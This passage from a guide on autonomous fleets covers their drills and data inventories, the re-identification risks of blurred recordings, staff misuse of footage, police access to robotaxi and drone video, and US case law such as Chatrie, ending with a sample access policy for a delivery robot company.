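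| Uses a test account to send the robots wrong destinations | The limit holds back most of the orders, and someone cuts off the account within ten minutes | The shift hears about it from the drill team |
| Orders the robots to park through the backup server, with the main one off | They all park, and the same account can't restart them | Staff can't log in to the backup because it checks passwords with the main server |
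| Rebuilds the central server from offline copies | It runs within the promised time and accepts only robots that prove they have the right software | Someone stored a necessary key only on the old server |

The second test checks whether passengers can reach the help line during an outage, a problem that passengers in Wuhan would have recognised. If the help line runs on the same cloud service as the fleet, it will fail when that service does. Even a help line on a separate service will receive a hundred calls at once. The drill team can have 20 colleagues call at the same time to see what happens to the last caller.

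A drill with twenty robots is enough to reveal a fault that affects every robot, as the Wuhan failure may have done. As in a staged release, twenty are too few to reliably reveal a rarer fault. If 2% of robots can't find their way off the pavement, monthly drills with twenty different robots each time have a 99% chance of including at least one of them within a year. Monthly drills also spread the tests across winter, summer and different shifts.

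Some drills should take place at night or on a public holiday, when the second person who has to approve a restart may be asleep with their phone off. The company should record how long each step took and compare the times with what it has promised the city. If the robots fail the first test, managers should fix that before spending money on the others, because until then, disconnecting a captured server will leave robots standing in the road.

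## Finding out what the fleet records about people

A fleet that passes every drill and keeps out every intruder can still record thousands of people without their consent. The machines need cameras to move safely, so a city or buyer has to find out what happens to the pictures.

Alongside the access inventory, the security lead compiles a data inventory. For each type of machine, it lists the sensors on board, the data the machine stores, the data it sends to the central server, who can watch live, and what the company derives from the recordings. Companies most easily overlook the derived data. A robotaxi's trip log contains no pictures, but a few weeks of entries can show where a regular passenger lives, works and worships.

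The lead should check the answers on a test machine by measuring how much data it sends in an hour while parked, while moving and while asking for help. If the total is far more than the listed contents would explain, something is missing from the list.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* is close to a complete inventory of the data the company's robot dog collects. Whenever a Spot is online, it sends the company performance metrics, such as how far it has walked and how often it has fallen. These contain no images or sound, but service logs can contain both. The owner chooses whether to send service logs automatically or only on request, and can stop the robot from logging images. Boston Dynamics deletes service logs six months after upload unless it still needs them for a repair or for improving its robots, a broad exception. Owners can read the performance metrics, but only the company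 can decrypt the service logs, so owners have to trust the company with them or keep image logging off.

### Robotaxis, drones and home robots

According to its privacy policy, Waymo records video in the cabin during trips, but records sound only during calls with its support staff or when a rider turns the microphones on. Outside microphones pick up sirens, and the company says it limits how much speech they collect. Waymo does not design its systems to identify people from the outside cameras, according to its *Cameras inside the car*, but different software could later search any images it has kept.

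Support staff can check cabin video to see whether a car is clean, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Motor1's *How Do They Know?* reports that they can also review it when a rider seems to have broken a rule, and may end the trip. InsideEVs says a car has nearly 30 cameras. It describes five friends who squeezed into one robotaxi and heard over its speakers that one of them had to get out. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed its service, described narrower access in *Cameras inside the car for safety and support*, where a specialist could watch live during a support call.

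The table fills in the inventory for a robotaxi like Waymo's, a typical drone and a home robot that maps rooms. An entry of "ask" means that companies' practices vary too much for a general answer.

| | Robotaxi cabin | Robotaxi, outside | Police or delivery drone | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, microphones | Cameras, laser scanners, siren microphones | Cameras, with zoom and heat sensing on many police models | Cameras, often microphones and a laser scanner |
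| Kept on board | Ask | Ask | Flight log, often the full video | Room map, schedule |
| Sent | Video that staff open | Pictures with each request for help, clips for training | Position throughout, video if someone is watching | Ask, especially about pictures of obstacles |
| Who can watch live | Support staff | Remote assistants | Pilot, and anyone the police give a link | Owner, and on some models the maker's staff |
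| Derived | Who travelled where and with how many others | Map changes, and possibly where particular cars park | Which homes it flew over, who attended an event | Floor plan, daily routine, where things are kept |

A drone records people along its route as well as at its destination. If its camera covers a strip 80 metres wide, a two-kilometre flight takes in 16 hectares, or about 400 homes in a suburb with 25 homes to the hectare. A police force that wants pictures only of the incident can have the drone start recording when it arrives. The force would then have no video if the drone hit something on the way, so the flight log would have to serve as evidence.

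The purposes for data listed in an inventory also change. TechSpot reported that in 2025 a researcher found an unreleased version of Waymo's privacy policy that described training generative AI on cabin video linked to a rider's identity. Waymo replied that it had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising, which does not address training. Each entry therefore needs a date, and the contract should require the company to report changes.

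### How often a fleet passes your door

A fleet's cameras pass through every district it serves many times a day, whereas a fixed camera watches one place and the neighbours can learn where it is. The fleet's images are all labelled with times from the same clock and positions on the same map, so an analyst can collect every view of a street corner without knowing which cars took them. Five hundred private drivers with dashboard cameras might record as much, but nobody can search all their footage together.

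If 500 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day in a city with 1,000 miles of street, they pass each stretch 75 times a day on average, or about every 19 minutes. If a car driving at 25 miles an hour can see a parked vehicle for 100 metres of its route, each view lasts about nine seconds. The 75 views add up to about 11 minutes, less than 1% of the day.

Brief views still reveal habits, because people tend to stay in places for a while. An average of about six robotaxis would pass a car parked for two hours, and if they came at random times, the chance that none passed would be about 0.2%. Someone who takes ten seconds to walk from the front door to the car would be in view on only 1.6% of mornings, but that is still about four times in a working year, at much the same hour each time.

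In practice, coverage is uneven because passengers want to go to the same places. If half the fleet's mileage were on a tenth of the streets, a robotaxi would pass every four minutes on those streets and every 35 minutes on the others.

O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, estimated how many sensor-carrying taxis it would take to scan a city. They used trip records from nine cities, divided the streets into short segments, and estimated each segment's share of all taxi traffic, *p*. If the taxis with sensors together drive *n* segments in a day, the chance that they all miss a given segment is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this chance over all segments gives the expected share of the city that goes unscanned.

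With *n* at 10,000, a main road that gets a thousandth of the traffic is almost certain to be scanned, while a back street that gets a millionth has a 1% chance. The first few taxis therefore cover many streets, and later ones add few. MIT News' *Taking a city's pulse with moveable sensors* gives the Manhattan results from the version published in 2019: ten taxis typically cover a third of the streets in a day and 30 cover half, but covering 85% takes more than 1,000.

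In these figures, a segment counts as "covered" if at least one taxi passed during the day, and the percentages leave out segments that no taxi in the data ever used. The Manhattan records come from a single day in 2011. Repeated coverage takes far more vehicles. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) reports an estimate that reaching half of Beijing within any given hour would take 1,700 taxis. *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets* (2024) cites a study finding that about 500 taxis could cover 90% of road segments in San Francisco, though unevenly.

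O'Keeffe wanted to measure things like air pollution, and regretted that taxis seldom visit some deprived areas. The same uneven coverage is a privacy risk, because a trial with ten cars can film a large part of a city centre every day. A city should therefore ask its privacy questions even when a trial is small. Robotaxis may also reach quieter streets than taxis did, because the company decides where empty cars wait.

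A company may keep much less than its cameras can record. If each car had 30 cameras, each producing five megabits a second, 500 cars working ten hours a day would generate about 340 terabytes daily, so the company has a financial reason to keep only selected clips. But a list of a million vehicle sightings, each with a time, a place and a number plate, would fit in about 100 megabytes. A company that deletes its video after a day can afford to keep that list forever, and a buyer who asks only about video won't learn about the list.

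### What blurring does and does not prevent

Many companies remove names, faces and number plates and call the recordings anonymous. Re-identification means linking records without names back to a particular person, and place and time are often enough to do it. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues published a study of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records showed only which mast each phone was near and the hour, but four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

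To put a name to one of those records, someone would still need to know four places where that person had been, and when, as an employer or a former partner often does. A fleet's records hold scattered sightings rather than the continuous trail in phone records, but they are more precise, with each sighting accurate to a few metres and a second.

Blurring faces and number plates works well against a stranger who comes across a single picture, and against a bulk search for one face or plate, but it does little against someone who can search by address. A blue estate car with a dented door that is parked outside the same house every night probably belongs to someone who lives there, even if its plate is blurred. Clothes, a way of walking or an unusual dog can also identify a pedestrian.

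Blurring may also leave enough detail to identify a face. In 2016 Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained image-recognition software to match blurred and pixelated faces to people in a known group, and its matches were correct far more often than random guesses would be. Covering the face with a solid block avoids this weakness.

Software has to detect a face before it can hide it. If it detects 99% of faces and the fleet records a million a day, 10,000 stay visible. One missed frame is enough to expose a person, and someone who appears in 20 frames has an 18% chance of being missed in at least one, if the misses are independent. In practice the software tends to miss the same hard-to-detect face repeatedly, so fewer people are exposed, but each in more frames.

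A buyer should also ask when the company blurs the pictures and what happens to the originals. If the car blurs the pictures before sending them, nobody at the company sees the faces. If the company blurs a copy for its engineers and keeps the original on its server, an intruder or a curious administrator can still open the original.

### Staff who see the recordings

Nine former Tesla workers told Reuters that groups of employees shared pictures from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*, The National, 2023). The pictures included a naked man walking up to a car and a child on a bicycle being hit by a car. Most of the employees involved were data labellers, who mark objects in recordings so that driving software can learn to recognise them, and they had a legitimate reason to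 see such material. Some had to study garage interiors because the cars had trouble backing out of garages.

Tesla told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording came from. The contents of a recording could also identify the owner. For example, some workers shared a video of Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's white submersible car, from a James Bond film, parked in a garage.

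The evidence is limited because only just over a dozen of the more than 300 former Tesla employees Reuters contacted answered, all anonymously. Reuters obtained none of the pictures and could not establish how common the sharing of recordings was. Some of those who answered said they had seen colleagues share recordings only for work. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions. A customer sued the company the day after Reuters published its report (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*).

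Tesla's managers sometimes told staff to stop posting in open channels, but the sharing continued in private chats. A tool that hid locations from labellers would have been a stronger safeguard and would have interfered little with their work, because they don't need an address to label a garage door. In *Letter to Tesla on vehicle camera recordings*, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked why neither the company's rules nor its technical measures had prevented the sharing.

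iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, collected images from the homes of employees and volunteer testers and sent them to outside labelling firms. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) describes how workers in Venezuela on a 2020 project posted at least 15 of the images to social media groups where they discussed their work. One showed a child and another showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot ended its contract with the labelling firm, Scale AI, and stressed that no customer's data was involved and that the testers had signed consent agreements.

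Half a dozen testers showed the magazine similar agreements, which permitted the use of images for machine learning but did not mention that people would look at the images. iRobot said that tests involving labelling had additional terms. The testers' agreements also had one person consent for everyone in the home, including children and visitors, and encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, away from the robot.

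Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that an independent security firm tested a Roomba for the foundation in 2022 and found no problems. This doesn't conflict with the other finding, because a security test checks for ways to break in, and the Venezuelan workers already had permission to see the pictures. The company lacked control over what they could copy. Labelling software can block downloads and mark each screen with the worker's name, though neither measure stops someone from photographing the screen.

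The home robot NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, lets remote operators see inside the home live. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year and that human operators would control it at first. Early buyers must agree to let 1X employees wearing virtual-reality headsets see through the robot's cameras and direct it, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. The operators can also hear through it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

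Owners of 1X's NEO robot can choose when an operator may connect and which rooms the robot may not enter, and the company says it can blur people. It also promises not to sell the data or build profiles of users, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. The limits on hours and rooms are probably the most useful protections because they prevent the robot from taking pictures at all, provided the robot enforces them rather than the server. Blurring people would still leave mail on the table and medicines by the bed in view.

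1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. That is a fair description of the trade, but guests and cleaners have no say in how much the owner shares. If 10,000 households each allowed two hours of remote operation a week, 1X would also need nearly 700 operators working 30 hours each, all able to see into strangers' homes.

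### What robots reveal without pictures

People can learn private information from a robot without seeing any recordings. Gong and colleagues reviewed research on privacy in robots that run on foundation models and sorted it by where the information leaks.

An AI model can leak some of the data a fleet records about people. By querying a model, researchers could tell whether particular pictures or robot movements had been in its training data. A model adapted to one person can also reveal information about that person through its behaviour. One household robot learns from a few examples where its owner likes things put, and anyone who runs a copy of the adapted model can learn those preferences too. In a model of surgery, the stored description of each surgeon's style was distinctive enough to tell surgeons apart.

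A robot can also leak information through its sensors, motor noise and network traffic. One team found that a robot vacuum's laser scanner could pick up traces of speech from the vibration of nearby objects. Other researchers worked out what a robot was doing from the noise of its motors, or inferred a household's routine from the timing and amount of a vacuum's encrypted traffic. These are laboratory results, and burglars have easier ways to learn when a house is empty. The findings matter more to hospitals and factories, where a robot's movements may reveal which procedures are being performed or which products are being made.

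Gong and colleagues found fewer defences for privacy than for security, and most of the privacy defences addressed only one kind of leak each. One makes an adapted robot return to its ordinary behaviour unless the owner's key is present. Another chooses routes that keep the robot away from private activities. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, so the recordings stay at home. The finished model may still reveal something about its training data.

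They also point out that privacy conflicts with security, because investigators need records of what a robot saw and did, but complete records are a privacy risk. For example, fleet companies record their operators' screens to supervise them, and each recording is a second copy of whatever the operator was watching. Each recording belongs in the inventory, with its own deletion date.

### Processing on the machine, deleting early and masking

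A company can reduce what it holds in three main ways, and each takes something away from the people who run the fleet.

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the machine | Pictures never reach the server or the staff | Engineers see fewer mistakes to learn from, and operators can't help without a picture |
| Short retention period | Limits how much an intruder or employee can look back through | Evidence may be gone before somebody complains |
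| Masked feeds | Viewers don't see faces and plates | Operators may miss where a pedestrian is looking, and masking can delay the video |

Few of the studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed measured how much a defence reduces a robot's performance, so buyers have little evidence beyond the supplier's claims. A supplier could handle requests with masked pictures for one month and unmasked pictures for another, then compare how often the answers were wrong.

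A machine that processes data on board can still send that data to the company. A 2020 article on Ecovacs vacuum cleaners argued for running the recognition software offline on the robot to protect privacy. A reader quoted it in a comment on Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, a 2024 post about the same company training its AI on pictures and sound from customers' homes.

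To train its software, a fleet company could have its cars send only the clips in which the software had low confidence, plus a small random sample of all video. The random sample would catch some of the cases where the software had high confidence but was wrong, which may be the most dangerous. If 500 cars each drive ten hours a day, a 0.1% sample comes to five hours of video a day, which the cars can mask before sending.

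The right retention period depends on how late problems come to light. On an average stretch of street in the earlier example, a company that keeps everything for 30 days holds 2,250 passes, and one that keeps three days' worth holds 225. Cars can automatically save the clips around a crash or hard braking, but not around a near miss they never noticed, and the pedestrian may take a week to complain. Two weeks might be a reasonable compromise for pictures from the street, if the company publishes the deadline. Logs of who opened which recording contain no pictures, and the company should keep them much longer because an employee's misuse may take months to surface.

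Masking faces suits remote assistance better than remote driving. An assistant who has to say whether a lane is closed needs to see cones and a police officer's hand signals, but rarely a face. The console can hide faces by default and offer a button that reveals them and records the operator's reason. Someone steering a machine past children on a pavement may need to see which way the children are looking, and may not have time to press a button first.

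A company can test its protections by trying to track a few consenting volunteers. Each volunteer walks an agreed route every day for a week and parks in the same few places. An analyst with an ordinary staff account then gets one volunteer's address and an hour to find out where that person went. If the analyst succeeds even though the pictures are masked, the company holds personal records, whatever its policy calls them, and should shorten the retention period or stop staff from searching by address. Finally, the volunteers should ask the company to delete their data, and a second search should check what is left.

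## Deciding who may use the recordings

In January 2026 a thief rode a Waymo robotaxi to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole an armful of clothes while the car waited outside, and left in the same car. The car had 29 cameras, and Waymo ties every ride to a user account. By June the police had not arrested or publicly identified anyone, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026).

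The police did not file a search warrant until April, after Waymo had deleted the cabin video, according to Carscoops' *A Thief’s Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching*. Waymo still had the exterior footage, but with the faces blurred. The account did not lead police to the thief either, perhaps because the thief had used stolen payment details or a disposable phone. Sergeant Tim Faye, the detective on the case, had expected a crime involving a Waymo to be easier to solve.

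Waymo has not published how long it keeps video. Based on the dates of the burglary and the warrant, Waymo kept this recording for at most about four months and may have deleted it after a few days.

### Delete early, or keep it for the police

The argument for keeping video is that robotaxis record crimes. 404 Media reported in April 2025 that Los Angeles police had published a Waymo car's video of a driver hitting a pedestrian to ask the public who the driver was. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports, from Phoenix-area police records, that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars there go unsolved and that officers repeatedly request video that never arrives. Many hit-and-runs go unsolved everywhere, so we would need to compare these crashes with others before blaming the missing video. Even so, officers have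 a fair complaint when their requests for evidence go unanswered.

The argument for deleting cabin video is that Waymo can't know in advance which ride will matter. To have the thief's video in April, it would have had to keep everyone else's too, and intruders, curious staff or lawyers in divorce cases might have got at it. The studio's own cameras filmed the thief taking the clothes and the police still had no name, so the cabin video would have helped only if it showed his face more clearly.

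The two aims conflict less than the burglary suggests, because the police only need the company to keep one clip while they apply for a warrant. If they had asked Waymo in January to save the recording of the ride, and Waymo had agreed, a warrant in April could still have been useful. Suppose each of a fleet's 500 cars records ten hours a day, and the company deletes recordings after 14 days. At any time it would hold 70,000 hours of driving, and a 20-minute ride would be one part in 210,000 of that.

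This only works if the police know within two weeks that a robotaxi was there, and if someone at the company answers them. In San Francisco they could have known the same day, because the studio's footage showed the car.

Police can sometimes act even faster. In Los Angeles in 2025, officers caught up with a Waymo carrying a suspect in a grocery store theft, switched on their emergency lights, and arrested the suspect when the car stopped.

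### Warrants, subpoenas and towed cars

Waymo considers giving footage to the police only in response to formal legal requests, such as search warrants and court orders, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in November, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026). Waymo says it checks that each request is valid and may contest or narrow it.

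Warrants and subpoenas offer different protection. To issue a warrant, a judge or magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police may take. A prosecutor, or a lawyer in a civil case, can usually demand records by subpoena without showing probable cause. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* points out that "court orders" can include subpoenas, so a city should ask a fleet company whether it would release video of a named person on a subpoena alone.

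The police can also bypass the company by taking the machine. TechSpot reports that officers have towed Teslas they believed held useful recordings. A delivery robot is easier to take than a car, and a thief could take one too. If the robot encrypts its recordings and the company holds the key, whoever has the robot still needs the company's help to view them.

### When the company calls the police

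On 6 July 2026 the police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds who they say had been drinking and shooting water beads while riding in a Waymo. Ding's *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026) reports that the company had alerted the police and remotely sent the car into a parking lot. The police wrote on Facebook, "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!", according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026).

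Mawakana's rule about formal requests doesn't cover this case, since nobody had made a request. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that Waymo's policy statements let its support staff watch live cabin video in urgent circumstances and share some data with the police to protect riders and others. The police then asked for the cabin recording as evidence and, according to FindLaw, were waiting for it before deciding on charges.

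A taxi driver might well have called the police too, but a driver decides only for their own taxi, while a fleet company sets one threshold for calling them on every ride in every city. If its staff reported everyone who looked drunk and underage, the company would be using its cabin cameras to enforce drinking laws without giving passengers a say. A sensible threshold is danger to someone's safety, and shooting from a moving car might meet it, even with a toy gun. The company should publish its threshold and count its calls to the police.

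The San Mateo case is also a small example of the power discussed earlier, in which one instruction takes passengers somewhere they did not choose. The instruction protected people in this case, but the company still needs a written rule on who may give one and when.

### How many requests

Waymo does not disclose how often or in what circumstances it shares footage, according to Gizmodo, which cites *Wired*. Publishing the number of times would not reveal anyone's identity, and without it a city can't tell whether the police see Waymo's video ten times a year or a thousand.

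Google's experience suggests how quickly police demands can grow once investigators learn that a company holds useful data. Its Location History service recorded where users' phones were about every two minutes. Police began to use geofence warrants, which order a company to list the phones that were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

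In July 2025 Google moved location records from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for them. Storing data this way also protects people from a foreign government that orders a maker to hand over its customers' data, because the maker doesn't have it. End-to-end encryption on a home robot has a similar effect, but a robotaxi company has to see the pictures, so it must rely on deleting them early. A city that buys its own robots can go further by keeping the recordings and the keys itself, which leaves the maker with only fault data.

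### Employers, advertisers and the next owner

Most of the people who may receive a rider's information are not police officers. The table lists what Waymo's November 2025 privacy policy allows the company to do.

| Recipient or use | What the policy allows | What a city might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever pays for the ride, such as an employer | The rider's identity, the time, and where the trip began and ended | Does the rider see this before booking? |
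| Parent of a teenager with a linked account | Trip details, live and past | Does it ever include video? |
| Advertising | Using personal information to tailor advertisements, in some cases | Is cabin video excluded? |
| Product development | Using information to improve services and develop new ones | Does this include training AI on cabin video? |
| A company that buys or merges with Waymo | Any and all personal information | Do Waymo's promises bind the buyer? |
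| Google, a sister company | Only with consent, to provide services to Waymo, or for the other reasons in the policy | How often does the last exception apply? |

Waymo keeps a rider's name, email and trip history for as long as the account stays active, so the trip history may outlast the video by years.

Riders can delete their accounts, and in some American states they can opt out of the sale of their data and of targeted advertising. These controls do little for pedestrians, who have no account and would have to tell the company when and where its cameras filmed them, but they rarely know this.

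A company's promise about recordings also lasts only as long as the company. 1X has promised not to sell data from its NEO robots, but if a company like it failed, a buyer might value the data more than the robots. A contract can require the seller to delete recordings before a sale, or the buyer to accept the old policy in writing.

### Drones sent to emergency calls

More and more police departments have their own camera drones. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop when an emergency call comes in and sends live video to the officers on their way. The police department in Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018.

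Every such programme in the United States needs a waiver from the FAA, because the drones fly out of the pilot's sight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the list of waivers. More than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies received one between April 2025 and February 2026, compared with 976 waivers in the seven years before. Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* reports that 410 of them came in the first two months of the FAA's faster process. The number of active programmes is lower, because some agencies with waivers have not started one, according to EFF.

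Automation lets one pilot oversee several drones, and it removes other staff as well. At the end of 2024, police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, got permission to fly without anyone on a rooftop watching the drone, according to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*. With fewer staff per flight, a department can afford more flights, but a drone on its way to a call may be recording while nobody watches its camera feed.

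Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*, count about 350 police drone flights in San Francisco in 2024, more than 1,100 from January to August 2025, and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026. The monthly average rose from roughly 140 in 2025 to 700 in 2026, or about 23 flights a day, each of which may pass over hundreds of homes.

### What the police gain

The police say the drones give officers "situational awareness" before they arrive, and supporters argue that this makes officers safer. The aviation regulator, the FAA, takes the same view. Its *Drone Debrief* describes drones that speed up the response to crimes, fires, road accidents and reports of missing people.

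A drone flying in a straight line at 15 metres a second covers three kilometres in 3 minutes 20 seconds, while a patrol car that has to drive four kilometres by road at an average of 40 kilometres an hour takes six minutes. The extra 2 minutes 40 seconds could matter a great deal if a caller has reported a gun, because the officers would learn whether there is one before they arrive. It matters much less when the complaint is loud music.

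A *Government Technology* analysis cited by EFF found that Chula Vista's police drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. The dangerous situations that police use to justify the drones may be a small share of the flights. Average arrival time is therefore a poor measure of whether a programme is worth having. A department should publish the times for each kind of call, and how often the video changed what officers did, for instance by showing that nobody needed to come. It can compare these results with those from similar calls on days when wind kept the drones on the ground.

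### What critics object to

EFF objects that a drone can see into back gardens and through windows from too far away for people to notice. It points to leaked San Francisco police footage, which showed how easily a drone could watch innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. EFF also objects that neighbourhoods with more emergency calls will be under heavier surveillance (DroneXL, 2024). Someone on a street with ten calls a week appears in far more police video than someone on a street with one, even if they had nothing to do with the calls.

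The recordings can also gain new uses after the city has approved the drones. EFF says that turning drone video into a number-plate database takes very little extra software, and that the supplier Flock Safety quietly added plate reading to its drones in 2025. A council that approved a camera for emergency calls may therefore end up with a system that can track cars.

Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the San Francisco police's use of drones has outpaced the department's policy, and that a new draft could permit general surveillance of the city with few limits. Many cities publish each flight's path and reason, often in real time. A California law requires police to give notice and adopt a policy before they acquire drones, then report on their use every year. The advance notice gives residents a chance to object before the city signs a contract.

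### Is a record of public streets private?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant for a search. Lawyers disagree about whether obtaining pictures of public streets counts as a search.

One argument is that police can use the recordings without conducting a search, because people on a public street are visible to everyone there and an officer who looks at them invades nobody's privacy. A camera on a passing car records only what an officer on the same corner would have seen, and if one such sighting is not a search, a thousand aren't either. On this view, people have also given up any claim to keep the pictures from the government, because the company already has them.

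In *Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation that the journey is private. The police had hidden a radio beeper in a container and used it to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The ruling still supports the police when they ask for a single clip of a crash. It gives less support for using drone recordings, which capture more than the road. Many police drones carry heat sensors, and in *Kyllo* (2001) the Court held that pointing one at a house was a search.

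The weakest step is the inference that because police may use one sighting of a car in public, they may use a thousand. In *Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS tracker on a car, five justices agreed that long tracking was a search even though the car was on public roads. They reasoned that police had never been able to follow someone for weeks without great effort, so people reasonably expected them not to. A fleet's archive removes the need for that effort. Following one car around the clock with two officers at a time takes 48 hours of work a day, while searching stored pictures for its number plate takes seconds.

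*Carpenter* (2018) extended the reasoning to records that a company holds. Investigators had obtained seven days of records showing which masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search, because the records covered everyone and let the police trace the past movements of a person they had not previously suspected. Earlier cases had treated bank customers as having handed over their cheques to the bank, but the Court refused to treat the suspect as having handed over his movements to the phone company.

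In *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that obtaining only two hours of location records was not a search. Police looking for a bank robber in Virginia had used a geofence warrant to get the records from Google's Location History. The Court reasoned that the police could pick whichever two hours they wanted from a database of everyone's movements. Six of the nine justices agreed that it was a search, though Neil Gorsuch reached that result by treating the records as Chatrie's own papers. EFF, which had filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, took the ruling to cover even brief surveillance of people's movements.

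It is unsettled how far this applies to fleet pictures. The majority set *Knotts* aside partly because it concerned public roads, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' surgeries with its owner. A robotaxi's outside cameras mostly see public roads, so a police lawyer could argue that *Chatrie* does not apply to them. But *Jones* also concerned a car on public roads. The fleet's records may not be much sparser than a phone's, either. The phone in *Carpenter* left about 101 location points a day, each accurate only to a large part of a neighbourhood, while the 500 robotaxis in the earlier example would pass a parked car about 75 times a day and place it within a few metres.

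Gorsuch raised the hardest question for the majority's approach, which is why two hours of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer may follow the same man for two hours. The majority's answer depends on the database, which lets police look up many people's past movements, while an officer must choose one person to follow in advance. On that reasoning, obtaining a single clip of a crash is probably not a search, but looking through weeks of fleet video for one car probably is. *Chatrie* does not settle the cases in between.

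Riders have stronger legal protection than passers-by. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that police would now normally need a warrant for the location data that the Starbucks app collects. Waymo's app also records the phone's location during every trip, so the same reasoning should apply to that data.

### What a warrant doesn't fix

The justices did not decide whether the *Chatrie* warrant was valid, and it is still unclear whether any geofence warrant can be. Police could seek a similar warrant for all the video from every robotaxi that passed within 150 metres of a crime in a given hour. The video might show the offender, but it would also show every rider and pedestrian nearby.

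In *Chatrie*, Google did some of the work that a judge should have done. It first gave officers a list of 19 phones without names. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the officers then asked for more data and account details on all 19, and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. Even among those nine, three had gone to places such as homes, a school and a hospital. A fleet company that hands over whatever a warrant seems to permit may therefore expose people whom a more careful company would have left out.

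Courts might not correct the mistake afterwards. American judges usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves faulty. Justice Samuel Alito predicted in his dissent that the ruling would make no difference to Chatrie's case.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a company from volunteering video to the police or selling it to an advertiser. European data-protection law applies from the moment the company makes the recording. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, pictures that could identify a person are personal data even without a name. The company must have a lawful reason and a stated purpose for collecting them, keep them no longer than that purpose requires, and assess the risks before it monitors public places on a large scale. People in the pictures can ask for a copy. Police forces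 follow separate rules, so a European city that wants drones has to check both sets of rules.

### A policy for one delivery company

The law leaves enough gaps that a fleet company needs its own rules. The hypothetical company with 500 delivery robots might delete street video after 14 days and adopt the following rules.

| Who asks | What they must provide | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Police who want to prevent deletion | Case number, place and time | Nothing yet. The company locks the clip away for 90 days |
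| Police who want to see a clip | A warrant that names the place and time | That clip, with uninvolved people masked |
| Police, when a life is in danger | A named officer's written reason, and the agreement of two managers | What the emergency needs, with a warrant to follow within three days |
| Lawyer with a subpoena | The subpoena, which the company asks a court to narrow | What the court orders |
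| Person in the recording | Time, place and proof of identity | Their own pictures, with other people masked |
| Company engineers | An approved project | Masked clips without locations |
| Advertisers and data brokers | No request accepted | Nothing |
| A buyer of the company | Written acceptance of these rules | Only what the company would still be holding anyway |

The company also has to choose what a locked clip contains. If robots blur every face before they send anything, the police will get only blurred faces, as Sergeant Faye did. If the robots also keep an encrypted, unblurred original for the same 14 days, police with a warrant can get it, but so might an intruder who steals the key. For a delivery robot on a pavement, blurring at once is probably better, because most of its footage shows people with no connection to any crime. The case for keeping an encrypted original is stronger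 inside a robotaxi, because assaults can happen there and the passengers know about the cameras.

Checking police requests does not need many staff. If the police sent 100 requests a year and each took three hours to check, that would be 300 hours, or about two months of one person's time. The company should publish twice a year how many requests it received, refused, narrowed and granted, and in how many the police claimed an emergency.

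### Signs that people are getting round it

Even with a written policy in force, staff, police or suppliers may find easier ways to get the recordings. Evidence of this usually appears in the logs before anyone complains.

Emergency requests are the easiest to abuse because officers can make them without first going to a judge. If officers claim a danger to life in 40 of the 100 requests but later obtain a warrant in only ten of those cases, they are probably using the emergency rule to save time. The police can similarly misuse requests that the company preserve clips. An officer who has 50 clips preserved but seeks a warrant for only two is using the 90 days to extend the retention period.

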